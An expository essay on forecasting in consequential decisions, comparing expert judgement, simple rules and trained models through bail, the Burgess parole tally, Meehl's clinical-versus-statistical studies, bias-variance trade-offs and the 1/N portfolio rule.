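# Human judgement, simple rules and algorithmic prediction in consequential decisions

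## The dispute and its terms

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to forecast whether the defendant will return to court, disappear or commit another crime. Doctors, loan officers and welfare caseworkers also make decisions that depend on forecasts, and psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have argued for decades over how to make these forecasts. One school includes the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments documented errors in human judgement. Its members hold that formulas predict better than people and should usually replace them. The other school, led by the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, holds that simple rules often work better than models trained on huge data sets, and that people who can assess risks themselves need less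 steering.

The judge can get her forecast in three ways. She can read the file, hear the lawyers, look at the defendant and form an impression. This informal weighing of the facts is expert judgement, which the older literature calls clinical judgement. She can also use a short rule, such as a card with five yes-or-no questions (Has the defendant missed a court date before? Is another charge pending?) on which three or more yeses mean high risk. Or she can consult a computer model. Its developers fit it to the records of many thousands of earlier defendants, including what each one did after release. It then estimates the probability of trouble in the new case from the combinations of facts that went along with trouble in the past. The card and the model both give statistical predictions, since each applies a fixed rule to recorded data. They differ in how much of the data they use and in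 whether anyone can follow the calculation.

### Forecast and decision

A forecast alone does not determine what the judge should do. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which founded much of this field, divides a choice into the alternatives open to the chooser, the outcomes that may follow, the probability of each outcome under each alternative, and the pay-off, meaning the value the chooser puts on each outcome. An expert, a card or a model supplies the probabilities, but the pay-offs have to come from somewhere else.

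A little algebra shows how much hangs on them. Let p be the probability that the defendant will abscond or reoffend if released. Let R be the harm of releasing someone who then does so, and D the harm of jailing someone who would have come back without incident. Release has an expected cost of p × R, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. A judge who wants the lower expected cost detains when

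p > D / (R + D).

If a judge counts a bad release as four times as harmful as a needless detention, her threshold for detaining a defendant is 1/5, or 20%. If she thinks the two are equally harmful, it is 50%. A judge with the lower threshold would jail a defendant with a forecast of 30%, while a judge with the higher one would release him, even if both judges agree on his risk.

Simon also listed a rule that ignores how likely each outcome is. A chooser who follows the max-min rule assumes that each alternative will turn out as badly as it can, and takes the one whose worst outcome is least bad. A judge who follows it, and who thinks a new violent crime is worse than any needless detention, will jail everyone who might conceivably commit one. More accurate forecasts would not change her decisions. So when critics complain that a court's algorithm causes too many people to be jailed, either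 the probabilities or the threshold for detention may be wrong, and more data will not correct the threshold.

### Bounded rationality

Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. This idea, called bounded rationality, holds that people decide with limited time, knowledge and powers of calculation, and that observers should judge their decisions with those limits in mind. Simon was arguing against a model in which a rational chooser knows every alternative, can work out what follows from each, and can rank all the consequences on one consistent scale. He saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

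The idea came from a 1934–5 field study in Milwaukee, which Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department ran the city's recreation facilities together and could not agree how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have balanced the marginal returns of the two. They couldn't, because nobody could measure the returns and the two managers had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, the other as a place where children play with adult help.

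According to Simon, people in such a position look for alternatives one after another and stop at the first that is good enough. He called this satisficing. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable, hears offers as they arrive, and takes the first that meets his figure, without estimating what another month of waiting would bring. With experience, he raises the figure if good offers are plentiful and lowers it if they are scarce. Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of a search. Simon tried a search of this kind on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen further moves allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, and had to examine fewer than 100.

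Simon said that a decision-maker can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that "neither approach, in general, dominates the other". The trained bail model optimises in a simplified world made up of the columns in a court's database. A judge who considers what the defendant's employer said at the hearing keeps more of the real case, but cannot claim to have found the best answer. On Simon's view, which of them does better in a given court is a question for experiment.

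### Heuristics, read in two ways

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. Everyone in the dispute agrees that people use heuristics, but they disagree about what this implies.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, called heuristics "quite useful" in general but concentrated on the severe and systematic errors they can produce. Their leading example is representativeness, in which people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely he resembles its typical member. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 professionals. Some subjects heard that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. By the rules of probability, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or about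 5.4, times as high for the engineer-heavy pool. Both groups gave practically the same answers. When a sketch carried no information about occupation, subjects said the chances were fifty-fifty, though with no sketch at all they used the proportions correctly. They had neglected the base rate, which is how common a condition or outcome is in the group concerned. A judge makes the same mistake if she feels sure that a sullen defendant will flee because he resembles people who flee, when hardly any defendants in her court do so.

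People can be confident in a judgement that is wrong. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt that he came to know each of them and could predict how they would do. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that results from the training school showed his assessments to be nearly worthless, and that he still had this feeling after he learned of the results.

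Gigerenzer disputes both the experiments and the standard behind them. In *The rationality wars*, which he presents as a participant's account, Gigerenzer (2024) points out that the experimenters had made up the sketches but told their subjects they were drawn at random. When his own group let people draw from a real urn, the neglect of base rates largely disappeared. Other errors shrank when researchers asked for counts of people, a format he has since promoted as natural frequencies, instead of the probability of a single event. These results are good evidence against treating the errors as fixed features of the mind. It is less clear how far they should reassure anyone about courtrooms. A judge sees a steady stream of defendants, which is more like drawing from an urn than filling in a questionnaire, but she never learns what the ones she jailed would have done.

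His positive programme goes back to Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the actor, so studying the mind alone explains only part of it. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, accordingly call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which people use it. No rule is therefore ecologically rational in every environment.

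Their best-studied rule, take-the-best, uses clues one at a time, in order of reliability. To guess which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, it first compares them on the most reliable clue, say attendance. If attendance differs, it picks the school with the lower attendance and ignores the remaining clues. If not, it moves to the next clue. Wang and colleagues report that in a test on 20 real prediction tasks this rule was on average more accurate than multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the clues at once, and that its lead was largest where there were few cases to learn from. With more data, regression matches and eventually exceeds its accuracy. In some environments, ignoring the later clues provably loses no accuracy. Suppose the correct weights for five yes-or-no clues are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Each weight is larger than the sum of all those after it,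 so the later clues can never outweigh an earlier one, and a linear model that uses all five makes the same choice as take-the-best.

The two schools are partly talking about different things. Representativeness is a name for a tendency and does not specify where a person looks for information, when she stops, or how she turns what she has found into an answer. Take-the-best specifies all of this precisely enough for a computer to run it. An unwritten habit can mislead in the same situations where a written procedure does well, so distinguishing the two resolves much of the dispute. Some disagreement remains, since Gigerenzer insists that the issue was always whether the laws of logic and probability are the right measure of good reasoning, not how often people depart from them.

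### Why both schools like rules

A procedure that a computer can run is an algorithm, whoever thought of it, so a follower of Kahneman has little reason to object to a heuristic once it is written down. Kahneman and Klein describe researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition as disposed to replace informal judgement with algorithms whenever they can, and one of their main reasons is that people are inconsistent. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* gives the example of nine radiologists who judged the same gastric ulcers on separate occasions and contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. Experienced software professionals who estimated the effort for the same task twice gave second estimates that differed from their first by as much as 71%. A written rule, such as a card with five questions, gives the same result whenever the answers are the same.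 Models that researchers built purely to imitate a group of clinical psychologists even tended to outperform most of those psychologists, which is hard to explain unless consistency alone improves judgement considerably.

Many of the formulas that beat experts in the early contests were also very simple, often just a count of the factors for and against. Both schools could therefore give the judge the same rule. They disagree about whether she should replace it with a trained model and how often she may override it.

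Kahneman shifted his position somewhat on this last point. Gary Klein, his co-author on a 2009 paper, had spent his career admiring experts, including fire commanders who reach good decisions without comparing options and nurses who spot infections in newborn babies before blood tests do. The two expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. Their test is close to Gigerenzer's ecological rationality, but it applies to experts rather than rules.

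### Risk, uncertainty and the stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's case against complex models rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. In *Heuristics*, Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) define risk as a situation in which all options, consequences and probabilities are known, and uncertainty as one in which some are not. Roulette and lotteries involve risk. Whether a new product will sell is uncertain, because something may happen that nobody foresaw. Neth and Gigerenzer argue that probability theory is the best tool for risk, while uncertainty calls for simple rules that hold up when conditions change.

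Gigerenzer distinguishes uncertainty in this sense from "ambiguity", where every outcome can be listed but the probabilities are unknown, as with a slot machine that has a hidden bias. He also separates out problems that are well defined but beyond calculation. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 61 towns has more routes to compare than there are atoms in the universe. The economist Milton Friedman thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid because we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

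Bail decisions have features of both risk and uncertainty. As in a problem of risk, the court can list the outcomes it cares about and use past cases to find how often they occurred. But those frequencies describe past defendants under the laws and policing of the time. How much this matters depends on how fast the defendants, laws and policing change, which we can't settle by definition.

Gigerenzer derives what he calls the stable-world principle from this distinction. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt in Behavioral Scientist from his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, he writes that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations where large amounts of data are ...". Chess and Go are his usual examples. He applies the principle to "all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future", so it covers newer and larger models too.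 In an interview with Fractal, an AI company, he went further and said there is no evidence that deep learning and other complex models do better than simple rules under uncertainty.

The interview claim is by far the bolder of the two. A complex model could work best in stable conditions and still beat a five-question card in unstable ones, though by a smaller margin. The principle also doesn't imply that any simple rule will do. Collins, in *The power of heuristics*, quotes Gigerenzer's own group as saying that only some simple heuristics perform well in any given environment. The principle could also become circular. If we call a situation stable only after a complex model has succeeded in it, no result could ever count against the principle. To test it fairly, we have to decide beforehand whether the situation is stable, and then use a simple rule and a complex model to predict the same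 new cases. Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data* (2022), list bail among the fields where complex algorithms have been less accurate than simple rules, so the principle can fail on the judge's own problem.

### Accuracy, understanding and authority

A clear result on accuracy would not settle whether the people concerned can understand a prediction, or who should make the binding decision. A Wisconsin case involved all three issues. Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The trial court ordered a report that included his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The score was high, and the court considered it among other factors when it sentenced him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Loomis could not inspect or challenge the formula because it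 was a trade secret. He appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him.

Katsikopoulos and Canellas note that the court relied on validation studies from other states or from the company that sold the program as evidence of its accuracy. Nobody in the courtroom could understand how the program produced the score. The judge formally kept authority over the sentence, and the Supreme Court said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. This leads Katsikopoulos and Canellas to wonder what the score was for.

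Improving on one of these points would not have resolved the others. Even if COMPAS had been extremely accurate, Loomis still could not have seen how it turned the facts about him into a high score. If the company had published the formula, the predictions would have been no more accurate. And a judge's authority to make the final decision offers little protection if she cannot tell when the score is wrong.

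Both schools sometimes treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. According to Gigerenzer, advocates of nudging, the policy of steering people's choices without forbidding any, moved from the finding that people make errors to the conclusion that governments should guide them, which requires a further argument about authority. His own warnings also require keeping the questions separate. Gigerenzer (2025), in *From the Page*, attacks what he calls technological paternalism, or government by algorithms, in which companies and states record minute by minute where people are and with whom, and expect people to trust that the records will improve the world. This objection is about power, so a study comparing a trained model's accuracy with that of judges or a five-question card would neither answer it nor prove it right.

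## Parole in Illinois and the contest between experts and formulas

In 1926 prisoners escaping from an Illinois penitentiary murdered a deputy warden. Police searched his office and found letters about a scheme in which he and other officials sold paroles for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of outside experts to study the parole system. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes how one of its members, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, devised a method for predicting which prisoners would break the terms of their release. Burgess was not primarily a statistician, and he sat in on a colleague's course to brush up on statistics. He published his results in 1928.

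### Burgess's tally

Burgess recorded 21 facts about each man, including his age, offence, criminal record, work history and type of neighbourhood. He scored each fact 1 if it favoured success on parole and 0 if it did not, then added up the points. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

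Two prison psychiatrists had also judged the men, marking each as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or doubtful. Later accounts agree on how well the psychiatrists did but disagree about the tally. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the figures from Meehl's book, and Recht gives different ones. Each percentage below is the share of that kind of forecast that came true.

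| Forecaster | Forecasts of success | Forecasts of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, Meehl's figures | 76% | 69% |
| Tally, Recht's figures | 86% | 51% |

Both rows for the tally may be right, because they may use different cut-offs for turning the number of favourable factors into a yes-or-no forecast. In Recht's figures, every man with at least ten favourable factors counts as a predicted success. A lower cut-off would mark fewer men as likely violators, and they would be worse risks on average. A larger share of the predicted failures would then come true, and a smaller share of the predicted successes, which is how Meehl's figures differ from Recht's. With the cut-off at ten, the tally equalled or beat each psychiatrist on both kinds of forecast. On Meehl's figures, the psychiatrists were somewhat better than the tally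 at predicting successes and much worse at predicting failures.

The comparison was uneven because the psychiatrists could call a man doubtful, while the tally classified everyone. Burgess did not report how often the psychiatrists used that option. Meehl thought it made the result safer, since they could leave out some of the men and still did worse. Meehl and Recht give the sample size as 1,000 men. In a later paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Meehl and the psychologist William Grove call that number a slip. They count three psychiatrists and 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three prisons. They add that Burgess chose his factors beforehand and did not tune their weights, so the tally had little opportunity to fit chance patterns in its own sample.

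Illinois began using parole prediction tables in 1933. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, explained to prison officials how they worked. When a man came up for parole, the board received the violation rate for the group he belonged to, say 30%. The board also had a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's account of the man's job prospects, and a hearing with the man himself. Burgess wanted board members to use their own judgement and warned against applying the figure "too mechanically". At one prison, violations had since run 24.4% below the rate in the table, which he credited partly to the board's choice of good risks and partly to better supervision. He had no comparison group of men released without the tables, so we cannot tell how much the tables contributed.

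The factors included race or nationality and a man's "social type", with categories such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. Stevenson and Cox trace them to eugenic criminology, which blamed crime mainly on inborn defects, and note that Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society. Recht stresses that Burgess wanted a more liberal and less political parole system. Even if race predicted violations well, that would not show that it should affect whether a man was released.

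Some of the 21 factors were themselves expert judgements, such as the personality type a psychiatrist had assigned. The tally was therefore an alternative to psychiatrists' predictions that still used some of their assessments.

### Meehl's question

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, rests on the distinction between gathering facts and combining them. A formula can use interview impressions, test scores and life histories once someone has recorded them as numbers or categories. Meehl asked which gives the more accurate forecast, a formula or a person weighing the same facts informally.

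Recht explains that the comparison between experts and formulas applies only under narrow conditions. There must be a short list of possible outcomes, as when predicting whether a parolee will reoffend or whether shock therapy will relieve a patient's depression. The expert and the formula must work from the same data, and a clerk or a machine must be able to process it. Meehl thought clinical skill was indispensable for open-ended questions, and he never proposed doing away with clinicians.

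Researchers often gave the experts more information than the formula. Pollock reproduces Meehl's account of a study by Sarbin, who followed 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw both numbers as well as further test scores, an eight-page form and an interviewer's notes, and then interviewed the student themselves. The equation's forecasts correlated 0.45 with actual grades for men and 0.70 for women, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' forecasts. In a larger study by Melton, with 543 freshmen and fourteen counsellors, eleven of the counsellors were less accurate than the equation and three were more accurate, but by margins that could be due to chance.

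Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the clinician or better. He drew a cautious conclusion because nearly all the studies dealt with success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness, and because he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested their equations on the same people whose records they had used to set the weights, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. Grove and Meehl later decided that the one result favouring the clinicians was due to a statistical error and should count as a tie.

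### What the later studies found

Grove and four colleagues then collected every comparison they could find in English since the 1920s, and published the full analysis in 2000. According to Grove and Meehl's summary, the 136 studies covered medical diagnosis, job performance, parole violation, business failure and much else, and a difference had to be about as large as that between 50% and 60% of forecasts correct to count as a win. (Recht takes the margin to be about five points.) By this standard, according to Behavioral Scientist, the formula won in 63 studies (46%), the expert won in 8 (6%), and 65 (48%) were ties.

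If the 136 studies are ranked from the experts' best result to the formulas' best, the median study falls among the ties, a few places short of the first clear win for a formula. The typical advantage for formulas was therefore probably a little under ten points, though Recht notes that when formulas were better they were often far better. He also reports a second meta-analysis, published in 2006 by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Of its 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% came out about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

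The ties give little support to critics of formulas, because in most of the 136 studies the experts had all of the formula's information and more. In those studies, a tie means that the experts gained nothing overall from the extra facts. Grove and Meehl would also count ties in the formula's favour because it costs less. That is fair when a clerk can complete the tally in minutes, but less fair when the inputs come from a psychiatrist's interview.

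Grove and his colleagues had hoped to find fields in which clinicians excel, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians came from no single field or profession and had nothing obvious in common. More training did not help the experts, and more experience made little or no difference. The evidence has a gap that matters to Gigerenzer's side of the dispute because, as Behavioral Scientist points out, most of the contests took place in stable environments with at least a modest amount of data. His stable-world principle would lead us to expect formulas to do well in those conditions.

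### Why rough weights are good enough

Experts may predict less accurately than formulas because they miss important facts or because they combine the facts badly. Some early studies separate these explanations. In one that Pollock excerpts, skilled readers of case interviews rated fairly complex features of each case, and a crude formula combined their ratings to predict whether the case would progress. Its scores correlated 0.52 with the outcome in a new sample of 47 cases. The readers' own forecasts from the same interviews had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

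A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia had a similar result. The formula, which Grove and Meehl describe, added up 30 ratings, using weights its author had set by judgement. Some of the ratings were speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. The formula correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff. The staff probably had an advantage, since their forecasts may have influenced their later ratings of how the patients had done.

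The psychologist Robyn Dawes took this further in 1979 with improper linear models. These add up the relevant facts using unoptimised weights, which may all be equal or even random as long as each has the right sign. For example, a steady job must count in a man's favour and an earlier conviction against him. Dawes found that such models still beat expert judgement. According to Behavioral Scientist, they also did surprisingly well against models with weights fitted to data in the areas he examined.

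Suppose a formula scores prisoners on two facts, how steadily they have worked and how long their record has been clean. Both are measured on a standard scale and correlate at 0.5 with each other, and the ideal formula gives work twice the weight of the clean record. A formula that weights them equally produces scores that correlate 0.98 with the ideal ones. If the clean record gets double weight instead, the correlation is still 0.93. But if the two facts get equal weight and a clean record counts against the prisoner, the correlation falls to 0.19. Most of the skill lies in knowing which facts matter and whether each counts for or against the prisoner, and experts are often good at that.

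Grove and Meehl found that formulas with fitted weights gave the best results across the 136 studies, ahead of plain unweighted sums. The advantage of fitted weights depends on having enough past cases to estimate them properly.

### Scoring by the average

Recht thinks none of this should surprise us, because the method of keeping score almost guarantees it. Suppose that two forecasters see only a man's written record. Men with identical records must then receive identical forecasts, so we can put them in one group. Let q be the share of the group who reoffend and p the forecast probability. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, with 1 standing for a new offence and 0 for none. The group's average penalty is

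q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right depends only on the group, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero when p equals q. The best possible forecast is therefore a statistic, the group's own rate of reoffending.

In a group where 30% reoffend, a forecast of 0.3 for each man has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a confident forecast of 0. Other scoring rules can have a different best forecast, but it still depends only on the group's reoffending rate, q. If the score just counts right and wrong answers, the best policy is to predict that no one in the group will reoffend, which is right 70% of the time. A psychiatrist who labels 30% of the group as future offenders, with no real knowledge of which men will reoffend, is right only 58% of the time.

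The same equation shows how much inconsistency, which Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise, adds to the penalty. They find that some experts are harsher than others, that experts disagree about which cases call for harshness, and that a single expert may judge the same case differently on another day, as the radiologists did with the ulcers. Suppose a psychiatrist's forecasts for our group average exactly 0.3, but he says 0.1 for half the men and 0.5 for the other half, depending on his mood. He has no overall bias, but his penalty is 0.25, the same as if he had said 0.5 every time. A model of his judgements would keep his average policy and remove the effect of his mood, which helps to explain why models of experts tend to predict better than the experts themselves.

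Recht's proof identifies the best forecast in hindsight, when q is known, but a working formula has to estimate q from earlier cases. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow 2,097,152 combinations, and a sample of 1,000 men leaves nearly all of them empty. Burgess avoided this problem by treating all men with the same total alike, whichever factors made it up. Recht also warns that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as the population changes, and that medical risk assessments may stay in use unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

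The proof also assumes that the expert knows nothing beyond the record, so it cannot explain why experts with extra information so often failed to beat the formulas. That explanation has to come from the evidence on noise and on how badly people combine facts.

### The broken leg

Experts often reply that they know something the formula leaves out. Private information is what a human decision-maker knows about a case that is missing from the algorithm's data. Meehl gave the standard example. A table puts the chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday at 90%, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. But this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will estimate a chance near zero and will almost certainly be right. If he stays home, the table's forecast of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.81.

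Private information can change the result of the parole example as well. In the group in which 30% reoffend, the psychiatrist again says 0.1 for half the men and 0.5 for the rest. This time he has noticed something real, and 10% of the first half and 50% of the second do reoffend. His penalty drops from 0.25 to 0.17, which beats the formula's 0.21. He gives the same forecasts as the moody psychiatrist and may be no more confident, so only the outcomes distinguish the two.

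Meehl's reply to the broken-leg objection follows from this. When a clinician says that a case is different, we should look up how often he has been right when he has said so before. If his exceptions do worse than the table, we should ignore them. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. In the cinema example, if we only count right and wrong answers, overriding the table improves accuracy when Glotz stays at home on more than half of the Fridays when someone predicts he will. He stays at home on 10% of all Fridays, so the reason for an exception has to be strong. A broken leg is easily strong enough, but a feeling that he looked tired at lunch probably is not.

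This is a good answer when experts claim exceptions often enough to be counted. It is harder to apply to an official who sees only one exception a year, because a useful record would take decades to build. Pooling the exceptions of many officials would produce a record sooner, but it would describe officials in general and might hide one who is good at spotting exceptions. If the same kind of exception recurs, someone can add it to the formula as a twenty-second factor, and the official then has no advantage left.

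Some critics reject averages altogether. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought that each delinquent was certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and that anyone who knew all the causes could say which. But nobody knows all the causes. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is as useless as the statistician's table.

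Recht's own objection, which concerns what the score rewards, is harder to dismiss. A doctor or trial judge may consider benefits to a person that the score doesn't measure, and that person cares more about his own case than about the average. If a judge releases a man because his children need him, the judge may be knowingly accepting a higher risk rather than making a forecasting error.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition offer some guidance when there is no record of an expert's exceptions. Parole seems to meet the first, a regular environment, to some extent, since a simple tally could separate a group in which 1.5% failed from one in which 76% did. It does badly on the second, a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An examiner may wait months or years to learn how a released man turned out and, like the bail judge,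 gets no feedback on the men who stayed locked up. It is therefore not surprising that experience added so little in Grove and Meehl's studies. A nurse who suspects an infection in a newborn can soon check her suspicion against a blood test, so there is more reason to trust her when she says a baby is different than to trust an equally confident prison psychiatrist about a prisoner.

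## Why ignoring information helped with portfolios and customers

Dawes showed that equal weights lose little accuracy compared with the best possible weights. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) go further in *Homo Heuristicus* and argue that using less information can make a forecast more accurate. This contradicts the traditional view, described by Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, that heuristics save effort but reduce accuracy. Extra information can make a forecast worse, even though a forecaster is free to disregard it, because using it usually requires estimating something from it, and the estimate can be wrong.

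### Bias, variance and overfitting

Suppose a baker sells 50 loaves a day on average, with a variance of 90, so sales on a typical day are nine or ten loaves above or below the average. She doesn't know the average and forecasts 48 every day out of habit. Her assistant forecasts the mean of the last n days' sales.

The baker's forecast is always 2 below the true average. This systematic error is its bias, and its square is 4. The assistant's method has no bias, because over many sets of n days its forecasts would average 50. But any one set of days may be unusually busy or quiet, so his forecasts scatter around 50. The variance of that scatter is 90/n. Neither of them can foresee whether tomorrow will be busy, which adds 90 to the squared error of both. Wang and colleagues give the general formula:

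total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error.

Without the irreducible part, the baker's error is 4 after ten days and the assistant's is 9. After thirty days, hers is still 4 and his has fallen to 3. Their errors are equal at 22.5 days. With the irreducible part included, her total is 94 and his is 99 after ten days, and hers is 94 and his is 93 after thirty, so the better method has only a small advantage when outcomes are very noisy.

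The Brier score for parole forecasts divides in the same way, and all of the moody psychiatrist's avoidable error was variance.

If the assistant calculates a separate average for each weekday, ten days of records give him only one or two days per average. A large wedding order last Monday may then inflate his forecast for next Monday. This is overfitting, which means fitting accidents in past data and so predicting new cases less well. A model with more adjustable parts can match past data more closely, but some of what it matches is accidental. Researchers therefore judge a method out of sample, on data they did not use to fit it.

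### Dividing money equally

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide money among risky assets to get the best trade-off between expected return and risk. His formula needs the expected return and variance of each asset and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two move together. An investor has to estimate 350 numbers from past returns for 25 assets, and 1,325 for 50. The alternative, known as 1/N, is to divide the money equally among the N assets, which requires no estimates. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, retells one of Gigerenzer's favourite stories, in which Markowitz split his own retirement money fifty-fifty to avoid feeling stupid if the market went sharply up or down.

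DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. Most of the models were other researchers' refinements of Markowitz's method, designed to cope with estimation error. According to the paper's 2006 draft, *1/N*, each model calculated each month's portfolio from the previous 120 months of returns. No model was consistently better than equal division on any of three measures, one of which was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's original method and for equal division.

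| Data | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, out of sample | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US portfolios sorted by firm size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With hindsight, optimisation would have greatly improved on equal division. Investors who had to estimate the inputs lost all of that advantage.

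DeMiguel and colleagues explain the loss with an example of two assets that each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and that move almost exactly together (their correlation is 0.99). The best portfolio is half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the formula puts 635% of her wealth in it, financed by selling short 535% of her wealth in the other. Her true expected return is still 8%, but her volatility is about 26%, compared with 20% if she had ignored the estimates and split her money equally.

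They also worked out how much data an optimiser needs. In the simplest case the investor already knows the risks and has to estimate only the expected returns. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, E that of equal division, and M the number of months of data. Equal division does better on average when

S² − E² < N/M.

The left side is the loss from ignoring the data, which stays the same however many months of data the investor collects. The right side is the loss from estimation error, which rises with the number of assets and falls with the number of months. The baker's comparison of 4 with 90/n has the same form. When the investor must also estimate the risks, and the figures resemble those of the US stock market, the optimiser needs about 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50.

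Six thousand months is 500 years, and Gigerenzer often quotes that figure to show the limits of optimisation in an uncertain world. But the calculation assumes that returns come from a single normal distribution that never changes. The optimiser does badly in this calculation because it has too little data, even though its world is perfectly stable. This is consistent with the stable-world principle, which asks for plentiful data as well as stability, but it says nothing about unforeseen change. (The seven historical comparisons do include whatever changes those markets went through.)

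The 500-year figure also depends heavily on how well equal division performs. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) gets similar figures by assuming that equal division achieves 85% of the best possible Sharpe ratio. If it achieved only 60%, the paper's formula would require about 714 months (60 years) for 25 assets, instead of more than 260 years.

### Attempts to beat equal division

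DeMiguel and colleagues presented 1/N as a benchmark and said they were not recommending it. Other researchers have since tried to beat it. Collins reports that Kritzman, Page and Turkington blamed the result on the short periods used to estimate returns. In February 2009, after the financial crisis, estimates based on the previous five years gave an expected return of −5.66% on American shares and about 3% on bonds. No sensible investor would have expected shares to return less than bonds while carrying more risk. With longer histories, or even invented but plausible expectations, optimised portfolios beat equal division. DeMiguel and colleagues had also tried estimation periods that grew as the months passed, with similar results, but these were still far shorter than 3,000 months.

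Collins also mentions a 2013 method by Behr and colleagues that beat equal division on six data sets, and work by Hsu and colleagues (2018) which suggests that most such results come from data snooping. A researcher who tries many methods on the same historical returns will find some that would have done well by luck. Testing a method out of sample is a weaker safeguard when the researcher already knows how the later years turned out. A small number of data sets may also happen to suit one method. Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* therefore proposes judging methods by their combined results on many data sets, and applies this test to 13 optimising rules that earlier studies had reported as beating equal division. A replication by Gelmini and Uberti (2024), *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, concludes that equal division is still hard to beat.

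Yuan and Zhou explain why equal division is hard to beat. If one common factor, such as the stock market, drives the returns on all assets, and each asset's remaining movements are largely independent, spreading money equally over many assets cancels most of the independent movements. The investor is left holding the common factor, which is the best portfolio available. In their simulations, where the best possible annual Sharpe ratio was 0.50, equal division reached 0.41 with five assets and 0.49 with fifty. In such a market the rule has almost no bias, so an optimiser has little to gain. Real markets fit this description only roughly. For the stocks in the S&P 500 index, portfolios optimised with hindsight had Sharpe ratios two to three times that of equal division.

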